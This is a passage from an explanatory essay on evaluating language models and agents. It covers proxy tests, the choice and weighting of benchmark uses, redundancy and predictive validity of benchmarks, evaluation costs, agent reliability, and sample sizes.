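This test is also a proxy, as its designers acknowledge, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. They defend it by arguing that people most need these tools for questions nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. A tool that fails on similar questions with known answers probably deserves little trust on the ones nobody can check. Passing the test would show less than failing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that doing well on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if the result rules out other accounts of the model that would do equally well on the proxy but fail elsewhere.

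Neither project had people use the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes three tests in which people would use an explanation to predict a model's behaviour, find the cause of an error or suggest a fix. The meal experiment is a reason to give the last two more weight, because predicting the model is the kind of task that gave misleading results in that experiment.

### Criteria depend on the purpose

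The explanations in the fraud study may still be useful to other people. An engineer who sees from them that the model relies on the digits of an IP address has found something to repair, even if the same explanations only slow an analyst down.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that a person's role doesn't reliably indicate what they need from an explanation. A doctor and a patient may both use a diagnostic model, but the doctor has to justify a recommendation and the patient has to decide whether to accept it. An outside auditor may want as much detail as the developer but know much less about machine learning. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they want to do, which they divide into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks.

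*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists qualities that researchers had wanted explanations to have, including faithfulness to the model, completeness, brevity and being easy to act on. Some of these conflict. A complete explanation is rarely brief, and if the model treats two similar cases differently, explanations of the two can't be both faithful and consistent. An engineer looking for a bug needs faithfulness, while someone making a quick decision may accept less of it in exchange for brevity.

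This gives evaluators a way to choose better proxies. People who take advice from an AI need to know when to doubt it, and asking them to guess its output doesn't test that. Liao and colleagues suggest, as speculation, asking them instead to judge from the explanation whether the AI's prediction is uncertain. This task costs about as much to run as the guessing task and is much closer to what people have to do when they take advice. Liao and colleagues ranked the qualities for each purpose by surveying experts and online workers. Such surveys can show what people think they need, but the meal experiment is a reason to check those opinions against performance.

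### Outputs with a right answer

Unlike explanations, much of a language model's output can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. If other software uses the output directly, for example to file invoices by date, a benchmark of similar invoices measures most of what matters, and trials with people would add little.

The warning about proxies applies when a person has to decide what to do with the output. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's answers without explanations were right 68% of the time, less often than the AI. People who saw explanations caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar meals than when they showed ingredients. The AI was equally accurate in both cases, so checking its answers against a key would have given the two versions the same score. These experiments show that accurate output and good decisions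 are separate things to measure. But they are few and involved simple yes-or-no judgements or a single firm, so they can't establish how large such effects are for people using a chat assistant.

The most useful response depends on the user's purpose, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. An engineer may want a coding assistant to produce the finished program, while a student may learn more from a hint. How much an error matters also varies, as it did for the merchant and the two firms screening job applications. A benchmark could report the two kinds of error separately at almost no extra cost, so each buyer can weigh them for its own use.

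## Which uses should be tested, and how many?

Nobody can test thousands of uses one by one, so an evaluator has to choose some to represent the rest. The evaluator can start from tests that researchers already have, or from records of what people do with the model. The two approaches lead to quite different lists of uses.

### A grid of scenarios and measures

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) started from existing tests. When a Stanford team led by Percy Liang released it in 2022, developers mostly reported scores on whichever benchmarks they preferred, and two well-known models might have hardly any tests in common. The team instead laid out a grid in which each row was a scenario, such as summarising English news articles, and each column was one of seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's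 stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right should be right. Robustness is how well the answers remain accurate after small changes to the question, such as a typing error.

With 16 core scenarios and seven measures, the grid had 112 cells, and Liang's team filled 98 of them for 30 models. The layout makes the choice of tests easy to criticise, because a reader can see which uses are missing. Nine of the 16 scenarios were some form of question answering, two were summarising news, and one was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. None involved writing an email, planning a trip or giving feedback on a draft. The team had drawn its tasks largely from the session topics of a research conference, the practice that Liao and Xiao object to. The team acknowledged that the list was incomplete, and each added scenario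 meant paying to run every model again.

### Lists built from usage

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) took job tasks from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers, choosing those that ChatGPT might let a worker finish in half the time. They sorted these tasks into six capabilities: summarising, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text or ideas, and finding information. They then checked the six against over four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had matched to a US list of job tasks.

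An evaluator can use the record to estimate roughly how many tests are needed. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of the prompts, and the top 500 made up just under 80%. A hundred well-chosen tests could therefore represent about half of this use, but the next 400 would add only about 30 percentage points. The remaining fifth of the prompts is spread across more than 34,000 tasks.

Miller and Tang placed each of the top 100 tasks under at least one of their six capabilities. Technical assistance featured in 65% of the usage they examined and reviewing work in 59%, followed by generation (26%), finding information and summarising (17% each) and structuring data (4%). The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities. Fixing a program, for example, involves both technical assistance and reviewing work.

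They then compared the six with about twenty benchmarks that the large developers report. They found no widely used test of structuring data or of reviewing work, the second most common capability. Existing tests sometimes matched the capability only loosely. For summarising, they favoured a benchmark in which a model has to find planted passages in long artificial texts. A model could do this very well and still fail to tell the woman back from leave that she has to book the table.

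The choice of uses also depends on whether one counts messages or people. Miller and Tang cite a finding that 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, yet nearly two-thirds of the heavily used prompts in the Claude data concerned technical assistance. They suggest that programmers exchange many messages with the model while other people ask once and leave. If so, a list based on messages would give more weight to programmers' uses than a list based on people would.

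The companies have since published newer figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers a sample of ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. The same three led in June 2025, with 29%, 24% and 24% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Programming made up 4.2%. The fastest-growing use in 2026 was making and analysing images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

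People use Claude differently. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. The report excluded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, but code and other technical work still made up about a sixth of the total. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These figures count conversations while OpenAI counts messages, and the dates differ, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap in coding, so a list of uses that suits one company's model may be a poor fit for another's.

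The mix of uses also changes over time. The personal share of Claude conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single week could therefore give an unrepresentative list of uses. The ten most common tasks on Claude made up 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% three months later, so a test of the top ten would have lost about a fifth of its coverage. Within six months of signing up, ChatGPT users double the number of different tasks they have tried, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, whereas HELM's core scenarios were all in English.

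Most evaluators can't draw up such a list themselves, because a handful of companies hold the usage records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that outside researchers have to rely on the companies' own analyses or on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use.

Even complete usage records would undercount the uses in which a model is weak, and those are often the ones most worth testing. Someone who got a poor answer about a tax return and never asked again leaves one conversation in the log, while someone who got a good answer may leave fifty.

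### What benchmarks leave out

An evaluator with a list of uses can check which of them existing tests cover. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this, with about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The evaluator types in a use, such as writing functions in the programming language Go. A language model writes three sample questions for that use, the tool finds the stored items closest in meaning to the samples, and an LLM judge removes any that are clearly off topic. The whole search takes about five seconds.

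To look for gaps, the team took 20 broad skills, varied one detail of each in six ways, and had the judge rate whether the items the tool returned were relevant. When the skill was writing a function in Python, 87% of the items were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. For stories, the figure ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A model's "coding" score is therefore likely to be mostly a Python score, which a company that writes its software in Go can't tell from the benchmark's name.

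Ten practitioners checked the judge with 4,260 relevance ratings, three for each item. On everyday applications, their average rating was almost the same as the judge's. On a set of topics that already had dedicated benchmarks, their average was 0.58 and the judge's was 0.88, where 1 is fully relevant. Because the judge's ratings were too high there, some of the gaps may be wider than the percentages suggest.

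Two tests with the same subject can also disagree about which model is best. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on dedicated benchmarks and again on the items their tool had found for the same use, keeping only uses for which people had confirmed that the items were relevant. The two rankings agreed well for some uses but partly reversed for others. Models near the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when they had to pick the best ending for a passage about it. "Solving puzzles" meant counting coloured objects in one benchmark and helping a beginner with a crossword in another. An evaluator who counts "puzzles" or "coding" as covered has to read some of the items to find out what they actually test.

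### How weights decide the winner

Combining the test scores requires choosing weights, and the result can depend on those weights more than on the models. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 72.5. With a weight of 0.2 on coding and 0.8 on writing, B wins by 74 to 66. The two tie when coding has a weight of about 0.43. In the June 2025 figures for ChatGPT, writing messages outnumbered programming messages by almost six to one. Weights based on those figures would clearly favour B, but a software company would probably choose A.

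A plain average also has weights, even though nobody chose them. If an evaluator averaged HELM's sixteen core scenarios, question answering would get nine-sixteenths of the weight because researchers had produced so many tests of it. The calculation for A and B also treats a point in coding as equal to a point in writing, but if the writing test is so easy that every model scores between 55 and 80, a 15-point lead on it is very large. Evaluators often rescale scores so that each test has the same spread, which solves this problem but makes every score depend on which other models are compared.

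Weighting uses by how often they occur is a sensible start, but frequency can be a poor guide to importance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, about a third of scientists' sessions with Claude were for data analysis, yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Another possible weight, from Anthropic's June report, is the amount of text the model has to process. Among work conversations, those that build an app use more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much as the median. Weighting by text instead of by number of conversations would raise the weight of apps relative to explanations about fifteenfold.

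Neither count reflects how much harm a bad answer does. Questions about a child's fever at night may be rare, but a wrong answer to one does much more harm than a dull birthday poem. Usage data alone probably can't determine how much weight such questions should get. An evaluator can at least publish the score for each use along with the average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Are many of the tests redundant?

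The missing Go tests would matter little if models that are good at Python were always equally good at Go. More generally, if scores on all tests rise and fall together, an evaluator can run a few and skip the rest, and the choice of weights hardly matters.

*Factor analysis* is the usual way to study this. Suppose a school gives its pupils twelve tests, and pupils who do well in reading also tend to do well in history and arithmetic. One hidden quality, perhaps general ability, might explain most of this pattern. If arithmetic and geometry scores are more closely correlated than general ability can explain, a second hidden quality might affect both. Factor analysis estimates how many of these qualities, called factors, are needed to reproduce the correlations between the tests. It analyzes only the *common variance*, the part of the variation in a test's scores that the test shares with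 the others.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this to a public leaderboard from July 2026, with models in place of pupils. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid work or work with tools. One of these was GDPval, which uses tasks from professionals' jobs. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

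The scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. Using a statistical rule chosen in advance, Zhu found only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule, so by this test they measure much the same thing as the academic ones.

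A second analysis gave a different answer. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between configurations. Three factors raised this to 81% under ridge regression, a method that adds up weighted scores, so the twelve benchmarks contain some information that their average loses. But the gain was small and depended on the method. The plain average predicted better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, which split the data by yes-or-no questions, though these methods were less accurate overall. The gain under ridge regression also appeared for the eight other benchmarks, so it is not evidence that economic tests are special.

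Two features of the study limit how far it can justify dropping tests. The eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the study didn't measure how well academic tests alone would have predicted the results. The models also differed greatly in age. In a school with pupils from six to sixteen, scores in almost any two subjects will correlate strongly because older pupils know more of everything, and the correlation will be weaker within a single class. Release date had a similar effect here, accounting for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few configurations the true change could range from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points.

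Someone following the progress of AI over several years could therefore probably manage with a few of these benchmarks. A buyer usually compares models released within a few months of each other, which is more like comparing pupils in one class, so the differences between tests are likely to matter more. An analysis of twelve benchmarks also cannot show whether a thirteenth would be redundant if it tested something the twelve leave out, such as the tone of a letter of complaint.

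### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Predictive validity* is how well its scores predict a separate outcome. Benchmark designers often provide little evidence of either. Zhu reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

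Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the predictive validity of four well-known common-sense benchmarks. They ran 23 open models on these and eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, noticing that a short story is physically impossible, or recognising sarcasm. They then tried to predict how the models in one family would do on each task from the results of the other families.

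The benchmarks consistently helped predict results on two of the eight tasks, false beliefs and impossible stories, and to a lesser extent on a third, which is about the unstated assumptions in a sentence. For sarcasm, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of six places out of 23. Overall, benchmarks correlated slightly less with tasks from their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas, so their names were little guide to which tasks they would predict.

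Gevers and Daelemans also tried repaired versions of the four benchmarks, in which other researchers had removed or reworded faulty items. These predicted the tasks no better, and one did much worse. The original WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while the reworded version had a correlation of 0.35. Removing bad items is still worthwhile, since a wrong answer key misleads anyone who reads the results closely, but it doesn't necessarily make a score more useful.

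The eight tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests, so this is evidence about whether one test predicts another. Nobody measured how well the models worked in actual use. Some of the tasks were also very short. One of the emotion tests had only 31 items, so few that chance alone would distort the ranking and make any benchmark look like a poor predictor.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, asked whether existing benchmark questions could predict what people prefer if each question had the right weight. They used the answers of more than 4,000 open models to about 21,000 questions. Nobody has ranked that many models by how helpful people find them, so they used reward models, which are programs trained on people's past choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward models scored each model's replies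 to a separate set of prompts. An algorithm then adjusted the question weights so that the benchmark would order as many pairs of models as possible the same way the reward models did. The team fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

| How the benchmark ranked the large models | Correlation with the helpfulness ranking | Pairs in the right order |
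|---|---|---|
| All questions with equal weight | 0.15 | 54% |
| Condensed version of the questions (metabench) | 0.20 | 56% |
| The single task that matched best | 0.49 | 68% |
| Questions with learned weights | 0.71 | 78% |

The plain average did little better here than chance, which would put half of the pairs in the right order, even though the questions clearly contained relevant information. In the leaderboard study, by contrast, a plain average predicted a hidden benchmark well. The two studies' models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the suspicion that benchmarks predict each other better than they predict what people want.

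The result in the table is also the most favourable one. When a different reward model was used in place of people, learned weights raised the correlation from 0.04 to only 0.33. Without special knowledge, the method needed roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. As few as 20 models could be enough if they were the right 20, but the team found no way to pick them in advance. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who already has a reliable ranking from real use may not need the benchmark. The method would be most useful to someone who has measured preferences for some models and wants to estimate them for new ones. It is still unknown whether the method works with the preferences of actual people.

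### When good scores came before poor results

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures and then disappointed in use. They sorted the causes into three groups.

They call the first cause *proxy displacement*, in which a convenient measure replaced the one that mattered. Programming benchmarks, for instance, mostly check whether code runs correctly, but in one study nearly 40% of the programs that a coding assistant wrote had security weaknesses. *Temporal collapse* is their term for mistaking performance today for a lasting benefit, as when students finish more exercises with an AI but later can't do similar ones without it. *Distributional concealment* occurs when a good average hides a group for whom the system fails. One healthcare algorithm used the cost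 of patients' care to estimate their medical need, and too few Black patients were enrolled in the programme it selected patients for.

This collection can't show how often good scores mislead, because it leaves out systems that worked out well. Several of the cases, including a hospital warning system for sepsis and a tool for predicting reoffending, don't involve language models. But the cases suggest two things an evaluator could add to a list of uses: how users do later without help, and how results differ between groups of users.

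Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure *utility*, which they define as what a person can do after using the system minus what the person could do before. A different measure compares what the person can do with and without the system at the same moment. A student may solve more problems today with the AI than without it and still be no better at solving them next month. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want separate results for each group, and give the example of an imaginary coding assistant that helps senior engineers (+0.4) but harms junior ones (−0.3). The average effect depends on how the groups are weighted, just as an average across tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. A firm with equal numbers of each would see a slight benefit on average, and one with three juniors for every senior would see a loss.

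### The best model may not be good enough

Most of this evidence concerns how models rank against each other, and two rankings can correlate perfectly even if every model is useless. Suppose three models score 92, 88 and 81 on a summarising benchmark, and readers can act on 60%, 52% and 45% of their summaries. The benchmark identifies the best model, but a buyer who reads 92 as "nearly always fine" will greatly overestimate how often its summaries are usable. The sepsis system among the 28 cases missed 67% of the patients who had the condition, so it could have been the best on the market and still been unreliable.

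Comparing models with each other, for example by the share of readers who prefer one answer to another, can't show whether a model is good enough, because the preferred answer may still be bad. The weights learned by Gutierrez and colleagues have the same limit, since they are meant only to rank models correctly. To find that out, an evaluator has to define success in a particular use, decide how much failure is tolerable there, and measure the success rate on cases from that use.

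Checking whether a model is good enough can take fewer test cases than finding the best one. Suppose a company will accept any tool that files at least 95% of its invoices correctly. It could test a tool on 60 invoices picked at random from its records. If the tool's true failure rate were 5% or higher, it would get all 60 right less than 5% of the time, so a perfect result is fairly strong evidence that the tool meets the standard. If two or three tools pass, the company can reasonably choose the cheapest. Telling a tool that is 95% accurate from one that is 96% accurate would take several thousand invoices for each. More cases are also needed where failures are more serious. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 cases without a single failure.

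## What does an evaluation cost?

Running 3,000 invoices through a model may cost only a few dollars, because each needs one short answer and the company already knows the correct one. Having an agent attempt 3,000 web tasks can cost thousands of dollars. An evaluator may have to pay for computing, building the tasks, expert grading and participants' time. Delays and the need for access to private data are also burdens, though they rarely appear in a budget.

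For short questions with an answer key, most of the cost is writing and checking the questions, and users of a public benchmark get that work for free. The computing is cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make rule-based decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight models for $5.35.

Computing is usually the largest cost of evaluating agents, because one attempt can involve dozens of calls to the model. Engineering time adds to that cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote shared software for the setup.

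Evaluations cost most to build and grade when the task is long and has no simple answer key. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can repeat the experiments of 20 published machine-learning papers. The team spent several weeks writing each paper's marking scheme with one of that paper's authors, and the schemes contain 8,316 requirements in total. An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, which costs thousands of dollars according to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*. An LLM judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini marks an attempt for about $66 and agreed with human graders on 83% of the requirements. Using the larger o1 raised the cost to $830 but agreement only to 84%. A judge that cost $8 agreed on 63%, compared with 48% for random guessing.

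In studies with people, the main expense is participants' time. The three fraud analysts spent a total of at least 60 hours reviewing purchases. Field studies also add delay. The telephone company's trial ran for four months, and developers can now replace a model in that time.

An evaluator that uses private data may lose the right to publish what it finds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

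### The price of a run

The cost of running a test, once it exists, is a product of five numbers:

*running cost = uses × items per use × repeats × models × price per graded run*

The cost per run covers both the model's attempt and the grading. Suppose an evaluator tests 5 models on 10 uses, with 200 items per use and 8 runs of each item. That makes 80,000 runs, which cost $80 in total at a tenth of a cent each and $80,000 at a dollar each.

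Both prices are realistic. *VLURes* (2025), a test of models that work with images and text, used an LLM judge to grade 1.28 million answers for an estimated $1,191, just under a tenth of a cent each. Kapoor and colleagues paid more than a dollar per run.

| Test | Runs | Bill | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based decisions (*The Paradox of Robustness*) | 16,564 | $5.35 | 0.03 cents |
| Answers about images, grading only (*VLURes*) | 1,280,000 | $1,191 | 0.09 cents |
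| Agent tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| Repeating a research paper (Starace and colleagues) | 20 | about $9,300 | $466 |

A test with few questions can still take a lot of computing time. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) used only 120 mathematics questions, but ran each one 80 times on each of 20 models. These 192,000 runs took 7,445 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models.

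HELM was already expensive to run in 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that evaluating BLOOM, a large open model, took 4,200 GPU hours for about 850,000 queries. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) says commercial models cost between $85 and $10,926 each to evaluate, and puts the total for all 30 models at roughly $100,000. That is more than twice what the agent leaderboard cost, but it covered far more runs.

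The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with tasks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. On average, running one agent cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected this to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. The leaderboard has since grown. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the leaderboard's records to calculate a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark, and a median cost of roughly $800 for running an agent on eight of the benchmarks.

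On PaperBench, a twelve-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400, so all 20 papers cost $8,000, plus $1,320 for grading. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the full price at roughly $9,500 per agent. Starace and colleagues also offer a version for about $4,200, in which the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. However, o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a weak proxy for the full one.

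### Paying more for the same tasks

Providers charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the scaffold largely determines how many tokens an agent uses. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to find a train, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of web page and notes. If the scaffold sends the model the whole history at every step, the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 40,000, for a total of 820,000. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025, those tokens would cost about $1 with GPT-5 and $12 with Claude Opus 4.1, before any discount for repeated text. A scaffold that sends only the latest 5,000 tokens would reduce that cost by about three-quarters, but it might leave out a fare the agent found earlier.

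On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40%, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how much the scaffold matters, but the model changed as well, so the scaffold may explain only part of the difference. They also found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's in SeeAct, so testing every model in the same scaffold can favour one company. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that another project, Exgentic, found a 33-fold range in cost between agent setups on identical tasks.

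Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. On eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, a cheaper option was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell when a model was allowed to reason more.

One likely reason is that many failures had causes that extra reasoning can't fix. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. A more expensive model may also cost more per token without being better at the task, and an agent stuck in a loop uses up tokens without making progress. Some of the benchmarks also have only about 50 tasks, and the team mostly ran each combination once, so random variation could easily have hidden a small real gain.

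On six of the nine benchmarks, accuracy tended to be higher when agents used more tokens. Scaffolds designed for one benchmark usually cost more than a general-purpose scaffold, but they were also more accurate in most of the reported comparisons. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a cheaper setup is as good, and they should publish the cost next to the score.

### Succeeding every time

A single attempt per task estimates an agent's average success rate but doesn't show whether it would succeed at the same task again. Evaluators who repeat the attempts use two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the share it solves in all *k*.

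Suppose an agent books the right train 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent. In eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once (pass@8), but the chance that it succeeds all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can ask for eight versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^8 is more useful to someone who has the agent book a ticket every week and doesn't check the bookings.

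Agents with the same average accuracy can have very different pass^k. An agent with 60% accuracy may solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, which makes its pass^8 60% too. If it instead has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run, its pass^8 is 1.7%. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an agent that fell from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight on τ-bench, a customer service test. That result lies between the two extremes, so the agent probably solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

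In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They score the consistency of results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

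All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated a score that combined consistency with how well an agent handles small changes and faults and how well its stated confidence matches its success. Over the two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, which tests questions that require web research, although accuracy improved a great deal. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

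Reliability is expensive to measure because repeating a test multiplies its whole cost. The five attempts at each of 191 tasks by 15 models make 14,325 runs, not counting the extra runs with reworded instructions and deliberate faults. Eight repeats of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $320,000, and eight of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent. Mistakes also become more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of runs they had paid for after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the test. An evaluator can save some money by repeating only part of the test or choosing fewer items.

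### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Each new generation of models makes it cheaper to reach a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined archived price lists with records of models' token use on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on difficult science questions and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, was also about fivefold, but it is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall at all.

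Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This range is rough because only a handful of models set a record on each benchmark. The two trends are compatible. If the price of a token falls to a tenth and the new top model uses a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

Much of the increase comes from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, paid $2,767 to evaluate o1 and $109 to evaluate GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. Evaluating 12 reasoning models cost the company about $430 each on average, compared with about $30 each for more than 80 other models.

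Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly level, and figures from late 2026 don't suggest a dramatic change. Running the full test once with GPT 5.2 Codex costs $225, according to *Evaluating More with Less* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost at several hundred dollars for recent leading models on the same test, but at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of them on SWE-bench Multimodal, where each attempt takes longer. As models master the older tests, evaluators have to use longer tasks to tell the best models apart, which raises the cost even if token prices keep falling.

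Cost also varies widely between models. An Artificial Analysis chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, described in August shows cost per task on a scale from $0.02 to $3. An evaluator can save most of the money by leaving out the most expensive models, but those may be the models readers most want to know about.

### Who can pay

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that universities, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they encounter technical problems. Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three runs each would cost about $170,000. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought funding on the order of $5 million for each of its three main work areas in 2026. Gundlach and colleagues write that private companies such as Artificial Analysis have the money to test many models, but publish only part of what they collect.

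Researchers without such budgets can still run tests like the $5.35 study of decisions, but they can't afford the long agent tasks, which often come closer to how people use these systems at work. Some developers help by giving researchers free use of their models, as OpenAI did for Kapoor and colleagues, and OpenAI and Google did for Rabanser and colleagues. This makes more outside testing possible, but the testers then depend on companies whose products they are judging.

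The main counterargument is that evaluation costs far less than training a leading model. If training costs $50 million, even the $320,000 version of the leaderboard, which covers nine models, would add less than 1%. A developer of such models therefore can't easily cite cost as a reason for testing each task only once.

The argument is much weaker for small models. The research group EleutherAI released 16 Pythia models with 154 saved versions of each, and testing all 2,464 versions can cost more than training the models did. The argument also doesn't apply to outside evaluators, who have no training budget to compare the cost with. Some of their spending is avoidable, since different groups often pay to run the same models on the same tests and rarely publish full results that others could reuse.

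## How far can the number of test runs be cut?

The most direct way to save money is to run fewer items. A benchmark score is an average over items, so an evaluator can estimate it from a random sample. If a model gets a share *p* of the items right, its score on *n* random items has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these margins:

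| Random items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points |
| 50 | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 14,000 | 0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so the first hundred items reduce it far more than any later hundred. They are usually enough to tell a model that scores 70% from one that scores 50%. Telling 70% from 72% would take about 4,000 items per model, or fewer if both models answer the same items, because a set that happens to be easy or hard then affects both scores.

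### Choosing the items

An evaluator can use the results of earlier models to choose questions better than a random draw would. If every earlier model got a question right, another right answer is no evidence that a new model is better than the rest. If models almost always get forty algebra questions either all right or all wrong, one of those questions can represent all forty.

*Item response theory*, a set of statistical models behind exams such as the SAT, expresses this in a formula. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

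*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*aθ* − *b*)))

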